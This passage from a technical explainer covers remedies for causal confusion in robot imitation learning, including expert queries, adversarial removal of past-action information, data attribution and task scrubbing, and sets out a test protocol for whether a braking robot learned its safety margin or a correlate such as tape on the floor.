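On MountainCar and Hopper, trial runs identified the true causes and undid most of the damage caused by the added correlate within tens of episodes. Expert queries also identified the true causes, and the resulting policies earned higher rewards than DAgger's with far fewer queries. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. On the Atari games, trial runs helped but expert queries did not, perhaps because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect substitute for scoring well.

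The method needs inputs that separate the possible causes, but no single pixel of a camera image represents the tape. For the games, de Haan and colleagues first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers, using a network that tends to represent different aspects of the scene with different numbers. To test whether this separation matters, they mixed MountainCar's three inputs together. After 20 expert queries, the reward was −165 with the mixed inputs and −140 with the unmixed ones.

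A robot can learn the wrong rule even from the right inputs. For example, safety margins of 0.30 m and 0.30 seconds both depend on distance and speed, so choosing those two inputs doesn't determine the form of the margin.

### Asking the teacher what matters

The teacher often knows which objects were important and can tell the robot. In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), teachers attach small printed markers to the relevant objects and describe what they are doing as they demonstrate. A camera tracks the markers, and a vision model finds the objects the teacher mentions.

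Training has two stages. In the first, the policy learns from images in which the software has blacked out everything except the relevant objects. Part of the policy's internal representation must also reproduce the markers' positions. In the second, another network learns to produce the same representation from the full images. The robot can then work without markers, speech or blacked-out images.

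In a user study, ten people taught a robot arm to put a cup under a coffee machine. In five minutes, they recorded about 9 demonstrations with markers and speech, or 11 without. Dai and colleagues then trained each method on seven minutes of data. The policy trained with the teachers' explanations succeeded in over 77% of tests, compared with about 40% for ordinary cloning, even though it used 13 demonstrations rather than 15. Eight of the ten participants had interacted with robots before, which may have helped them choose useful markers.

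A simulated test produced a larger difference, but the result is harder to interpret. The demonstrations showed a block on the left or right of a table, and the test put it in the middle. *CIVIL* almost always picked it up, while the other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. But *CIVIL* had also been trained on extra images of randomly placed blocks, labelled with their positions, so blocks in the middle were not entirely outside its training data.

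Marking the obstacle would exclude the tape from the first stage of the braking robot's training, but it would also exclude anything the teacher forgot to mention, such as a doorway that people sometimes come through. The marker would show the robot what the teacher is being careful about, but not why they keep 0.30 m away, which the teacher may be unable to explain.

### Removing information about past actions

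When the likely correlate is the demonstrator's previous action, an engineer can try to hide it without asking anyone for help. Bansal and colleagues proposed *dropout*, which randomly blanks the inputs that might reveal past actions, so that the policy can't depend entirely on them during training. de Haan and colleagues found that dropout helped on MountainCar and Hopper, but much less than choosing among the possible causes did.

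Wen and colleagues remove the information more selectively. Their policy compresses recent observations into features, then chooses an action from them. During training, a separate network, the *adversary*, learns to infer the previous action from the features, while the policy learns features that make this difficult. The adversary also receives the current action, so training doesn't push the policy to discard information that the two actions share.

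In the brake-light recordings, the demonstrator brakes in frames 46 to 50, and the light is on from frame 47. Given that the demonstrator is braking now, the adversary can predict that they were also braking one frame earlier and be right in four of the five frames. The light would let it get frame 46 right too, so training pushes the policy to discard information about the light. Information that an obstacle is close doesn't improve the prediction by itself, so the policy can keep it.

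Wen and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots whose policies received joint positions but not speeds. The table shows average rewards, where higher is better.

| Robot | Cloning, one frame | Cloning, two frames | Two frames with dropout | Wen and colleagues' method | DAgger, 1,000 queries | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 830 | 2,150 | 2,240 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 223 | 1,086 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
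| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 577 | 671 | 812 (500,000 queries) | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −80 | −54 | −15 | −10 |
| Walker | 363 | 592 | 283 | 1,296 | 2,170 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 406 | 1,250 | 1,270 | 1,336 |

The method beat ordinary cloning on all six robots without any new data, although its prediction error was higher. On Hopper, using the adversary alone made the error on test recordings more than ten times as large but also more than doubled the reward. Wen and colleagues had not yet seen a significant improvement with camera images.

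Seo and colleagues later proposed past-action leakage regularisation, which has the same aim but penalises a statistical measure of the leaked information, so it needs no adversary.

All these methods can remove memory that the robot needs. In HalfCheetah, a policy with no memory, given one frame instead of two, couldn't work out its speed, and its reward fell from 820 to −38. Selective removal can also discard useful information, though less obviously. In the braking recordings, the speed is 1 m/s in frame 46 and 0.8 m/s in frame 47, so it reveals the previous action as clearly as the light does. The adversary would therefore push the policy to discard its speed, which it needs to calculate the stopping distance. This problem is inferred from the example, however, and Wen and colleagues' results suggest that a policy can often keep enough information to work well.

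Hiding past actions also does nothing about the tape, which would be on the floor whatever the demonstrator had just done.

### Finding the demonstrations that cause failures

An engineer can change the recorded demonstrations instead of changing how the policy learns. *CUPID* (2025) presents a method for finding the demonstrations that made a policy fail. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) describes its use on a real robot arm that had to pull a book from a shelf.

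The right movement was a horizontal pull if nothing was on top of the book, and a vertical pull if another book was, because a horizontal pull made the top book fall. The recordings contained equal numbers of both movements, but horizontal pulls were more common in front of a white background. When the researchers tested the policy with the white background always in place, it often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, and succeeded only 44% of the time.

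To find the demonstrations responsible, the method runs the policy and records whether each run succeeds. For every demonstration, it estimates how weighting that demonstration more heavily in training would have changed the probability of the actions the robot took. It then multiplies these influences by the outcomes and averages over the runs to score the demonstration.

In a simplified example with invented influences, a success counts as 1 and a failure as −1, and the robot succeeds in 11 runs and fails in 14. A demonstration with an influence of 0.1 on each success and 0.6 on each failure scores (11 × 0.1 − 14 × 0.6)/25 ≈ −0.29. One with an influence of 0.5 on each success and 0.1 on each failure scores about 0.16. The method removes the demonstrations with the lowest scores.

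In the bookshelf experiment, those were mostly horizontal pulls in front of the white background. After the researchers removed half of the demonstrations and retrained the policy, it succeeded in 21 of 25 trials (84%), up from 11 of 25 (44%). Every test used the white background, so the result doesn't show whether the policy got worse in front of the other one.

Two other ways of selecting data did much worse. One trained a classifier to distinguish states in failed runs from states in successful ones, but the classifier itself picked up a correlate of failure, the book on top, which was present whenever the robot failed. The other favoured consistent movements, so it kept the horizontal pulls and gave almost no improvement.

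Removing demonstrations worked because the recordings included some vertical pulls in front of the white background. In the braking recordings, the tape is always 0.55 m in front of the obstacle, so every subset has the same problem. The engineer has to record new runs with the tape in other places, including places with no obstacle nearby. Xing and colleagues removed the shortcut in π₀ in a similar way. Even with the tape moved, the robot could not learn whether to brake earlier at higher speeds, so the demonstrator should vary the speed too.

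*CUPID*'s method also needs failures to learn from. A falling book is an acceptable failure, but an engineer who needs 14 collisions should produce them in simulation.

### Remedies for vision-language-action models

Two methods from autumn 2026 address shortcuts in generalist policies that let the camera view or background determine which task the robot attempts. Both change what the policy learns from its images.

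Gerigk and colleagues call theirs *task scrubbing*. During training, a small classifier learns to guess the task from the policy's visual features. The same training step changes the features in the direction that makes the guess harder. The policy still has to learn the right actions, so the total loss is

L = L_action + w·L_task,

where L_task is the classifier's error, w sets the strength of the effect, and the visual part of the network receives the classifier's training signal with its sign reversed. The task information doesn't disappear, because a new classifier can still recover it after training. But the visual features keep changing during training, which makes the written instruction a more reliable guide to the task.

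In training, each of two simulated tasks had its own viewpoint. The table shows results from tests that either kept these pairings or swapped them.

| Model | Success, swapped views | Shortcuts taken, swapped views | Success, familiar views |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| π₀ | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |
| π₀.₅ | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

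The average for π₀.₅ combines two training runs in which task scrubbing worked and a third in which it failed, with the policy still taking the shortcut about 90% of the time. On a real robot that placed cups to the left or right, scrubbing raised one model's success rate with swapped colours and backgrounds from 0% to 100%, though this was in a single training run.

Gerigk and colleagues chose w partly from results with swapped cues, so an engineer who doesn't know which cue to swap can't choose it the same way. They also tested the method only on pairs of tasks.

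*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* describes DILL, a method that starts with copies of the training videos in which the viewpoint, lighting or camera has been changed. One network learns to give the same description to a clip before and after the change, and another learns to describe only those visual conditions. The policy then learns to predict the first network's description of the next few moments and uses the prediction to choose its actions.

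With swapped viewpoints, DILL raised success from 0% to 58% and reduced the shortcut score from 0.73 to 0.05. The baseline had not trained on the altered videos, so some of that gain may come from the extra variety. In a separate test of visual changes, where both models had trained on the altered videos, DILL averaged 69.1% and the baseline 38.2%. The strongest other model, OpenVLA-OFT, averaged 57.7%. It did better than DILL when the lighting or background changed but much worse when the camera moved.

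Neither method can easily be used to teach a robot how careful to be. Task scrubbing works because the instruction names the right task, which gives the policy a better cue to rely on. The braking robot has no instruction telling it when to brake, and it sees both the tape and the obstacle through its camera. DILL requires the engineer to decide in advance which visual changes are irrelevant. If a shiny reflection is the only sign of a wet floor, a policy trained to ignore lighting could miss it and fail to brake early.

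### Distribution shift or hidden causes

Researchers disagree about what these remedies need to fix. Spencer and colleagues argued in 2021 that much of what others call causal confusion is distribution shift. On this view, the robot needs experience of the states its own actions lead to, and it can get that through interaction without a causal model.

Others emphasise causes that only the expert can see. In Shao and colleagues' analysis, described in the previous section, a robot can't recover the expert's private information from demonstrations.

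These views imply different results as an expert labels more of the robot's own runs. If the problem is distribution shift, the robot's performance should approach the expert's even if the correlate is still visible. If the robot can't observe a cause of the expert's actions, its performance should level off below the expert's, because the expert keeps giving different labels to the same observation.

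A wet floor that the braking robot can't see might halve its deceleration. The demonstrator would then brake at 0.80 m instead of 0.55 m to keep the same 0.30 m reserve. At 0.70 m, the demonstrator's label would be "brake" on wet days and "drive on" on dry days. If half the days are wet, about half the labels will be "brake", and collecting more won't resolve the conflict. The engineer can add a sensor or make the robot always brake as if the floor were wet. A gentle test of the brakes may also reveal the slippery floor, but the policy then needs to remember the result.

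The experiments give the first view considerable support when the policy's inputs include everything relevant. de Haan and colleagues also tried GAIL, an imitation method that trains on the robot's own runs until they resemble the expert's. Including the previous action in the input made no significant difference to GAIL's performance on Hopper, although GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes of training. In Wen and colleagues' tests, DAgger performed nearly as well as the expert on four of the six robots.

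Hopper and the humanoid are the exceptions. On Hopper, DAgger's reward was 1,120 after 1,000 queries, compared with the expert's 1,780. On the humanoid, it was 812 after 500,000 queries, compared with the expert's 4,963. The expert had information about speeds and external forces that the policy did not receive directly, so a hidden cause might explain these gaps. But more queries might have helped on Hopper, and a humanoid is hard to control even without a hidden cause, so these results don't show whether one was responsible.

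The braking robot can have either problem, and the tape adds a third case that falls between them.

| Problem | Expert labels on the robot's own runs | New recordings with the correlate changed | New sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake light | help, because the light stays off until the robot brakes | help | unnecessary |
| Tape | help only if the scene or speed changes | help | unnecessary |
| Wet floor that the robot can't see | don't help | don't help | helps |

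Unlike the brake light, the tape stays the same no matter who is driving. Interaction in the same room at the same speed may therefore never reveal that the robot is braking for the wrong reason.

### When a takeover helps

A takeover can supply the missing evidence because it shows what a person does in a state that the policy reached. But it only helps if either the correlate or the cause is present in that state without the other. The table covers five situations for a policy that brakes at the tape.

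| Situation | What the policy does | What the supervisor does | What the correction shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded, at 1 m/s | stops 0.30 m short | nothing | there is no correction |
| A cleaner has removed the tape | drives on | brakes at 0.40 m | brake for an obstacle without tape |
| The tape is 3 m in front of the obstacle | stops 2.75 m short | may drive the robot on | tape alone is no reason to brake |
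| The obstacle is gone but the tape remains | stops for no reason | may drive the robot on | tape alone is no reason to brake |
| As recorded, but at 2 m/s | approaches the tape at full speed | brakes at 1.20 m | brake before reaching the tape |

In the first situation, the policy looks perfect, so nobody discovers the mistake. A takeover can even reinforce it. If the robot drifts sideways and the supervisor takes over, straightens it and stops at the usual place, the correction adds another example of braking at the tape.

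The third and fourth situations show that a harmless takeover can provide evidence about the robot's caution. An engineer who codes the takeover as "no progress" should give the earlier frames no safety label but can still train on the correction. If the supervisor decides the needless stop isn't worth correcting, that evidence is lost. Expert Intervention Learning would make the problem worse by treating the stop as acceptable.

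In the second situation, the supervisor brakes later than the demonstrator did, so the correction has a reserve of only 0.15 m. This doesn't have to reduce the robot's margin, because HG-DAgger adds only the supervisor's actions to the data, and a policy that brakes 0.55 m from any obstacle fits both those actions and the original recordings. A method that also copies the robot's own steps would add examples of the robot still driving forward 0.53 m from an obstacle, which contradict the demonstrator's recordings.

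One informative takeover may still have little effect on training. At ten frames per second, 100 recorded runs contain 5,000 frames, while the correction adds only five frames of braking without the tape. The tape rule is wrong on about 0.1% of the combined data, and a large network could memorise those frames as an exception. The engineer can give the five frames more weight or use them as the expert's answers in de Haan and colleagues' method, which would then compare policies on those frames alone. The tape policy gets all five wrong.

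That method could also improve the timing of requests for help. People take over when they dislike what the robot is doing, which may have nothing to do with the correlate. A robot-gated system could instead request help when policies that rely on different inputs disagree. An ordinary ensemble might miss these moments, because its networks may all have learned to use the tape and would then agree. The experiments described here don't test such a gate.

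Waiting for a useful takeover is slow and can be dangerous. Suppose the tape is missing in one run out of 50, and the supervisor catches 60% of the dangerous approaches. Without retraining, 1,000 runs would include 20 without the tape, resulting in 12 useful takeovers and 8 collisions. An engineer who suspects the robot relies on the tape could remove it, replace the obstacle with a foam block, and collect the same 12 corrections in 12 runs with an attentive supervisor.

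## Testing whether the robot learned the margin or a correlate

People who buy or certify a robot usually can't inspect its training, but they can change its surroundings and watch what it does. The test needs the robot, a foam block in place of the obstacle and, ideally, the recordings the robot learned from, which show what else was present whenever the demonstrator was careful. The robot's learning should stay off so that every run tests the same policy.

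### Writing down the rival rules

The tester starts with the reason for caution that the robot's maker claims it learned, in a form that predicts where the robot will brake. For the braking robot, the claim is that it keeps 0.30 m in reserve beyond its stopping distance. Other rules fit the same recordings:

- brake at the strip of tape
- brake 0.55 m from any obstacle, at any speed
- repeat the last action
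- brake 4.5 seconds after the run begins.

The last rule fits the recorded runs because each one has 45 frames of driving, at ten frames per second, before the braking starts. A tester who always starts the robot from the same place would never notice this rule.

Before the first run, the tester should write down what each rule predicts for every test. Otherwise it is too easy to find an explanation for a surprising result afterwards.

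### Obstacle and tape in all four combinations

The main test is to run the robot with and without the obstacle, and with and without the tape. The table applies to a robot already moving at 1 m/s.

| Scene | Learned the reserve | Learned the tape | Repeats its last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle and tape | brakes at 0.55 m | brakes at 0.55 m | hits the block |
| Obstacle, no tape | brakes at 0.55 m | hits the block | hits the block |
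| Tape, no obstacle | drives on | stops 0.25 m past the tape | drives on |
| Neither | drives on | drives on | drives on |

The scene with both repeats the recordings, so it can't separate the reserve from the tape. The scenes with only one of them can.

A robot that repeats its last action never moves if it starts at rest, so some runs should start from rest, including runs with nothing in the way. A robot that brakes after 4.5 seconds would stop at the same place in all four scenes, and would hit the block if it started 2 m closer.

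Running all four combinations of tape and obstacle, each present or absent, exposes faulty policies that removing only one of them would miss. If only the tape is removed, a policy that brakes for either one still brakes correctly, though it would also stop for stray tape in an empty corridor. Removing only the obstacle misses a policy that brakes only when both are present, because that policy correctly drives on in this scene but would fail to brake for an obstacle without tape.

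Any change also makes the scene less familiar, which could disrupt the policy for reasons unrelated to the tape. The tester can check this by changing something that none of the rules mention, such as the position of a background chair. If the robot then brakes badly too, its failure without the tape is only weak evidence that it relied on the tape.

Ten runs of each scene will usually reveal a rule that governs much of the robot's behaviour. If the policy stopped for the tape half the time, the chance of seeing no stops in ten runs would be about one in a thousand. If it stopped 10% of the time, the chance would be 35%.

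Published perturbation tests often cover only part of such a table. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) trains policies with six irrelevant cubes in fixed positions and tests them without the cubes, which corresponds to removing the tape. Xing and colleagues swapped viewpoints and scored reliance on the shortcut separately from task success. The separate score mattered because, as the training data became more varied, policies stopped following the viewpoint before they could do the task. For a while, the success rate stayed at zero even though the shortcut was disappearing.

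A success rate can also leave the cause of a failure unclear. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), swapping the positions of two objects reduced success to 0% on all five tasks for both policies tested. The policies may have reached for the old position, or approached the right object and missed. A tester should record where the robot went, or in our case where it braked, as well as whether it succeeded.

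### The same history with a new destination

Detecting a planner that merely continues its past movement requires a different test, one that keeps the history the same but changes the right action. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* does this for driving, starting with 3,888 real drives recorded in the Waymo Open Dataset. Its benchmark keeps the first second of each drive, then searches the lane map for other destinations, as far from the car as the original, that the car could have reached by going straight, turning or changing lanes. Including the originals, this gives about 9,096 scenarios.

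The test is *closed-loop*, which means the planner's actions determine what it observes next. A drive is complete if the car gets within 2 m of its destination. The table compares MTR, a planner trained by imitation, with a version that adds reinforcement learning.

| Planner and destinations | Completed | Collided | Left the road | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR's most probable path, original destinations | 51.0% | 12.2% | 4.1% | 32.7% |
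| MTR's most probable path, expanded set | 20.6% | 13.8% | 4.3% | 61.3% |
| MTR's path nearest the destination, expanded set | 30.8% | 15.6% | 8.9% | 44.7% |
| With reinforcement learning, expanded set | 49.6% | 22.3% | 26.8% | 1.3% |

MTR predicts paths from past movement and the map, without knowing the destination, so its drop from 51.0% to 20.6% may be weaker evidence of copying than it looks. It completed about 1,980 of the original drives and about 1,870 in the expanded set, which is roughly what we would expect if it drove the same route in each scene wherever it was supposed to go.

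The third row is fairer, because at each step the software picks whichever of MTR's six predicted paths ends nearest the destination. Completion is still only 30.8%. But the paper gives no matching figure for the original destinations, and the new routes may be harder, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from copying.

The collision figures also don't show whether the planner kept the human drivers' safety margin. When the simulator replayed the recorded human drives among simulated cars that reacted to traffic, 17.6% ended in a collision, because the other cars no longer moved as they had on the road. MTR's collision rate was lower, but 32.7% of its drives got stuck. The benchmark tests whether a planner can do something other than continue its past movement and doesn't measure clearance.

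### Changing speed, load and brakes

The four scenes can't distinguish a robot that keeps 0.30 m in reserve from one that always brakes at 0.55 m, because both rules produce the same behavior at 1 m/s with the original brakes. Changing the speed or the braking strength moves the edge of the unsafe set, so the two rules leave different clearances. The table gives the predicted clearance under each rule after the robot stops. The row with a load assumes a 20 kg robot whose brakes provide 40 N of force.

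| Test | Reserve of 0.30 m | Reserve of 0.30 seconds | Always brakes at 0.55 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | 0.30 m | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.30 m | 0.15 m | 0.49 m |
| 1.2 m/s | 0.30 m | 0.36 m | 0.19 m |
| 1 m/s with a 5 kg load | 0.30 m | 0.30 m | 0.24 m |
| 1 m/s with brakes at 1.25 m/s² | 0.30 m | 0.30 m | 0.15 m |

These tests can distinguish the three rules without causing a collision. Testing at 2 m/s would show the differences more clearly, but a robot that brakes at a fixed point would hit the block.

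The tester should measure the stopping distance directly in each condition. A load may change it less than the table suggests if the tyres slip before the brakes reach their limit, because extra weight also gives the tyres more grip.

The tests should also include speeds and loads missing from the training data. A robot that has seen demonstrations at 1 m/s and 2 m/s could have learned a separate braking point for each speed. In simulated tests from *IMPACT* (2026), an ordinary imitation policy succeeded less often as objects got heavier. Training on a wider range of masses helped, but success still fell at higher masses, especially outside that range.

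#### Whether the robot can sense the change

A robot can measure its speed but may be unable to detect a hidden load or worn brakes. *RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested five pretrained policies in simulation under eleven physical changes that the camera couldn't reveal. The average success rate was 27.8%. When an unseen force of 35 N pulled on the arm, one policy planned the same motion and sent the same commands as before, and the box it was carrying fell short of the basket.

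If the braking robot hits the foam block when its brakes are weakened, it is unsafe in that condition, but it may still have learned the right rule. If the policy has memory, the tester can check by letting it make a few gentle stops first. If it still doesn't brake earlier, it either can't estimate its braking strength or doesn't use the estimate.

Zhang and colleagues raised average success to 62.9% by comparing the robot's commands with its actual motion and correcting later commands. This correction works when the plan is still right and the robot can apply more force. The braking robot's demonstrator already brakes fully, so a stronger command would change nothing. The robot has to start braking earlier, which means changing its plan.

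Passing such a test doesn't prove that the robot adjusts, either. Agia describes a robot arm that had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle, by sliding it or by picking it up first. Two thirds of the demonstrations used sliding. The researchers then changed the bin's weight distribution, which made sliding unreliable but left the bin looking the same. The original policy always slid the bin and failed all 25 trials. After they removed demonstrations that had contributed to the failures, the policy picked the bin up more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials. It didn't have to detect the change, because picking the bin up worked anyway. Likewise, a robot that always brakes at 0.80 m would pass the test with weak brakes. Researchers would have to compare its braking points across several conditions to see that it never adjusts.

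#### Changing one thing at a time

A robot that copes with one physical change may not cope with another. *PiHand* (2026) compares three policies for a simulated robot hand, changing one factor at a time. Changes in friction affected all three similarly, but with objects at four times their normal mass, one policy lost 11.7% of its success rate, while the others lost 52.8% and 67.2%. A test of friction alone would not have shown this difference, though each result comes from a single training run.

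The same learned policy can also pass or fail depending on the controller that carries out its commands. In *Multimodal Interaction Estimation for Contact-Aware Adaptive Impedance Control* (2026), an imitation policy had to pour from a container with an unknown load of 0.85 kg. With a soft controller, the arm hit the table and failed all three trials. It failed two of three with a stiff controller and none with one that adapted to the load. A tester should therefore keep the controller fixed while testing for a correlate, and repeat the safety tests after any retuning.

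### Comparing clearances with the demonstrator's

A count of successful stops can fail to show that a robot keeps a smaller margin than its demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator stops 0.30 m short of contact on average and the robot 0.20 m, each with a standard deviation of 0.05 m. If the clearances follow a normal distribution, the robot makes contact about once in 30,000 stops, so both would almost certainly succeed in all of sixty test runs. Measuring the clearance in ten stops by each would usually reveal the difference, because the standard error of the difference between their averages is only about 0.02 m.

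*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) reports measurements from a simulated arm trained by reinforcement learning to reach a target past two pillars whose size it couldn't observe. The minimum clearance from the pillars was 9.6 mm for a policy trained with only a collision penalty and 47.9 mm for one trained with an extra penalty for getting close.

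When Hao increased the pillars' radius from 30 to 55 mm, the second policy still reached the target without a collision more than 88% of the time, while the first policy's success rate fell below 10% at the largest radius. The second policy kept the same path rather than adjusting to the bigger pillars, so the extra 25 mm would have reduced its clearance from 47.9 to about 23 mm. A tester who looked only at the success rate could have concluded that the policy had learned to allow for pillar size, when it had a fixed buffer larger than any change in the test.

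For the braking robot, the tester should record the smallest margin in each run, calculated with the braking strength measured in that condition. The whole distribution matters, particularly its low end. With 60 runs, the three smallest values give a rough estimate of the worst 5%.

The demonstrator should drive under the changed conditions as well, so that the tester doesn't fail a robot that copied this person's reserve correctly.

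If the maker has specified a minimum distance, the tester can score each run by how far the robot stays above it. Wan and colleagues describe a general version of this score, called the *satisfaction margin*, which is positive when a run meets a requirement and negative when it doesn't. Unlike a pass or fail result, it also shows by how much the run met or missed the requirement. With a minimum of 0.10 m, stopping at 0.25 m scores 0.15 and stopping at 0.05 m scores −0.05.

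#### How few studies make the comparison

Direct comparisons of a cloned robot's clearance or force with its human demonstrator's are rare. Several studies come close but measure something else.

*HAD-Gen* (2025) compares simulated driving, learned from human data, with the real recordings. The two speed distributions had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.353, where 0 means identical. This single number doesn't show whether they differ at dangerous or harmless speeds.

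*Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026) compares a robot's paths with the demonstrated ones using the *Hausdorff distance*, the farthest that any point on either path lies from the other path. This distance is the same whether the robot passes 0.10 m closer to an obstacle than the demonstration did or 0.10 m farther away, and it does not measure speed.

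*MobileH2R* (2025) trains a mobile robot to take objects from people by imitating computer-generated demonstrations, and measures how changing the demonstrations affects contact. When the demonstrations no longer avoided future obstacles, the robot's rate of contact with people rose from 10.9% to 16.1%, while its success rate fell by only 4.0% on average. The careful demonstrations made the robot safer, but the contact rates don't measure how much of the demonstrations' clearance the robot kept.

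Force should be treated the same way as clearance. *Continuous Manifold-Decomposed Impedance Retargeting for Contact-Rich Imitation Learning* (2026) compares two ways of preparing the training data for a robot that wipes a surface. On the real robot, the ordinary method succeeded more often than the new one (9 of 10 trials against 6 of 10) but pressed harder, with an average peak force of 8.55 N against 5.58 N. These averages include only successful runs, and a robot may well press hardest when it fails, so a safety test should measure force in every run.

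### Counting human help and inactivity

A test is of little use for measuring the margin if a person can step in before the robot reaches it. The tester can disable the takeover control and leave only an emergency stop, as Yin and colleagues did for their robot hand. The person holding the stop button should stay out of the camera's view, in case the robot has learned to be cautious when it sees someone there.

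Each button press then counts as a separate outcome. Suppose that, in 60 runs, the robot stops properly in 54 and touches the block in two, and the person presses the button in the other four. If the tester discards those four runs, the contact rate is 2 in 56, or 3.6%. If the tester assumes all four would have ended in contact, the rate is 6 in 60, or 10%. The report should give both figures.

Tests also need to count inactivity separately. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, sorts runs into four groups by whether the robot completed the task and whether it stayed safe. Its main measure is the share of runs that did both, which excludes runs where the robot avoided harm by doing nothing.

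*SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) counts violations per opportunity. If the rule is to keep a stable grip until release, each new grasp is an opportunity to break it. For the braking robot, each approach to an obstacle would be an opportunity. One robot might make 100 approaches and stop too close in five, while another makes ten and stops too close in two. The second has fewer violations but a rate of 20%, compared with 5% for the first.

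Huang and colleagues tested seven robot policies on simulated household tasks and found that successful runs could still contain violations. Wan and colleagues report the same pattern across the benchmarks that score safety separately, where policies that complete more tasks are not safer.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose the robot completes 60 independent runs without a collision. If its true collision rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

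p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049.

After 60 runs without a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as 4.9%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a robot that approaches obstacles 100 times a day would have about five collisions a day.

| Independent runs, none with a collision | Highest collision rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1% |
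| 2,995 | 0.1% |

With no collisions in more than about 20 runs, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. One collision in 60 runs raises the limit to about 7.7%. The first row shows why three successful pouring trials, as in the controller comparison above, can't establish that a robot is reliable. Wan and colleagues recommend reporting the number of runs behind every success rate so readers can calculate these limits themselves.

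The limits apply only to runs in which a collision could happen. If the tester divides 60 runs equally among the four scenes, only 30 include the obstacle. If none of those 30 ends in a collision, the collision rate could still be as high as 9.5%. The scene with the obstacle but no tape has only 15 runs, so its limit is 18%.

The runs also have to be independent. Sixty runs from the same starting position, with the same block and lighting, may be little more than one run repeated. If the tester holds six sessions of ten runs, and everything that affects the result stays the same within a session, the 60 runs carry only as much information as six, and the limit rises to 39%. Starting positions, obstacle positions and lighting should vary from run to run, and the tests should take place on several days.

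Few testers can carry out 2,995 physical runs, which is another reason to measure clearance. Ten stops can show that the typical margin has shrunk, but they will probably miss rare large errors. The tester can look for those in simulation, then reproduce the worst cases with the foam block.

### Correlates that nobody listed

A robot that passes all these tests has not been following the tape, a fixed distance, its last action or a timer, at least in most runs, but it could still be following something else. If every recorded obstacle stood in front of a pale wall, and the foam block does too in every test, the robot may have learned to keep its distance from pale surfaces. It would then adjust correctly for speed and brakes but still drive into a dark cabinet.

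Adding the wall to the crossed test doubles the number of scenes to eight. Ten such factors would need 1,024 scenes, or 10,240 runs at ten runs each. Setting every factor at random before each run takes fewer runs. In 60 runs that include the obstacle, each factor would be present in about half, so the tester can compare the average clearance with and without that factor. If individual clearances have a standard deviation of 0.11 m, the difference has a standard error of about 0.03 m, which is small enough to detect a factor that shifts the clearance by 0.10 m. With ten factors, one may appear to matter by chance, so the tester should check any positive result with new runs. This method can also miss factors that matter only in combination.

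Randomising helps only with factors someone has thought of. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't identify which shortcuts policies learn from large, mixed datasets. Running part of the test in a building absent from the training data would change many unlisted factors at once. If the robot fails there, the tester may not know why, but can return to the crossed design to investigate.

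If the maker adds recordings of the four scenes to the next version's training data, that version may pass the test because it has memorised what to do in them. The next tester will then need different markings, obstacles and rooms.
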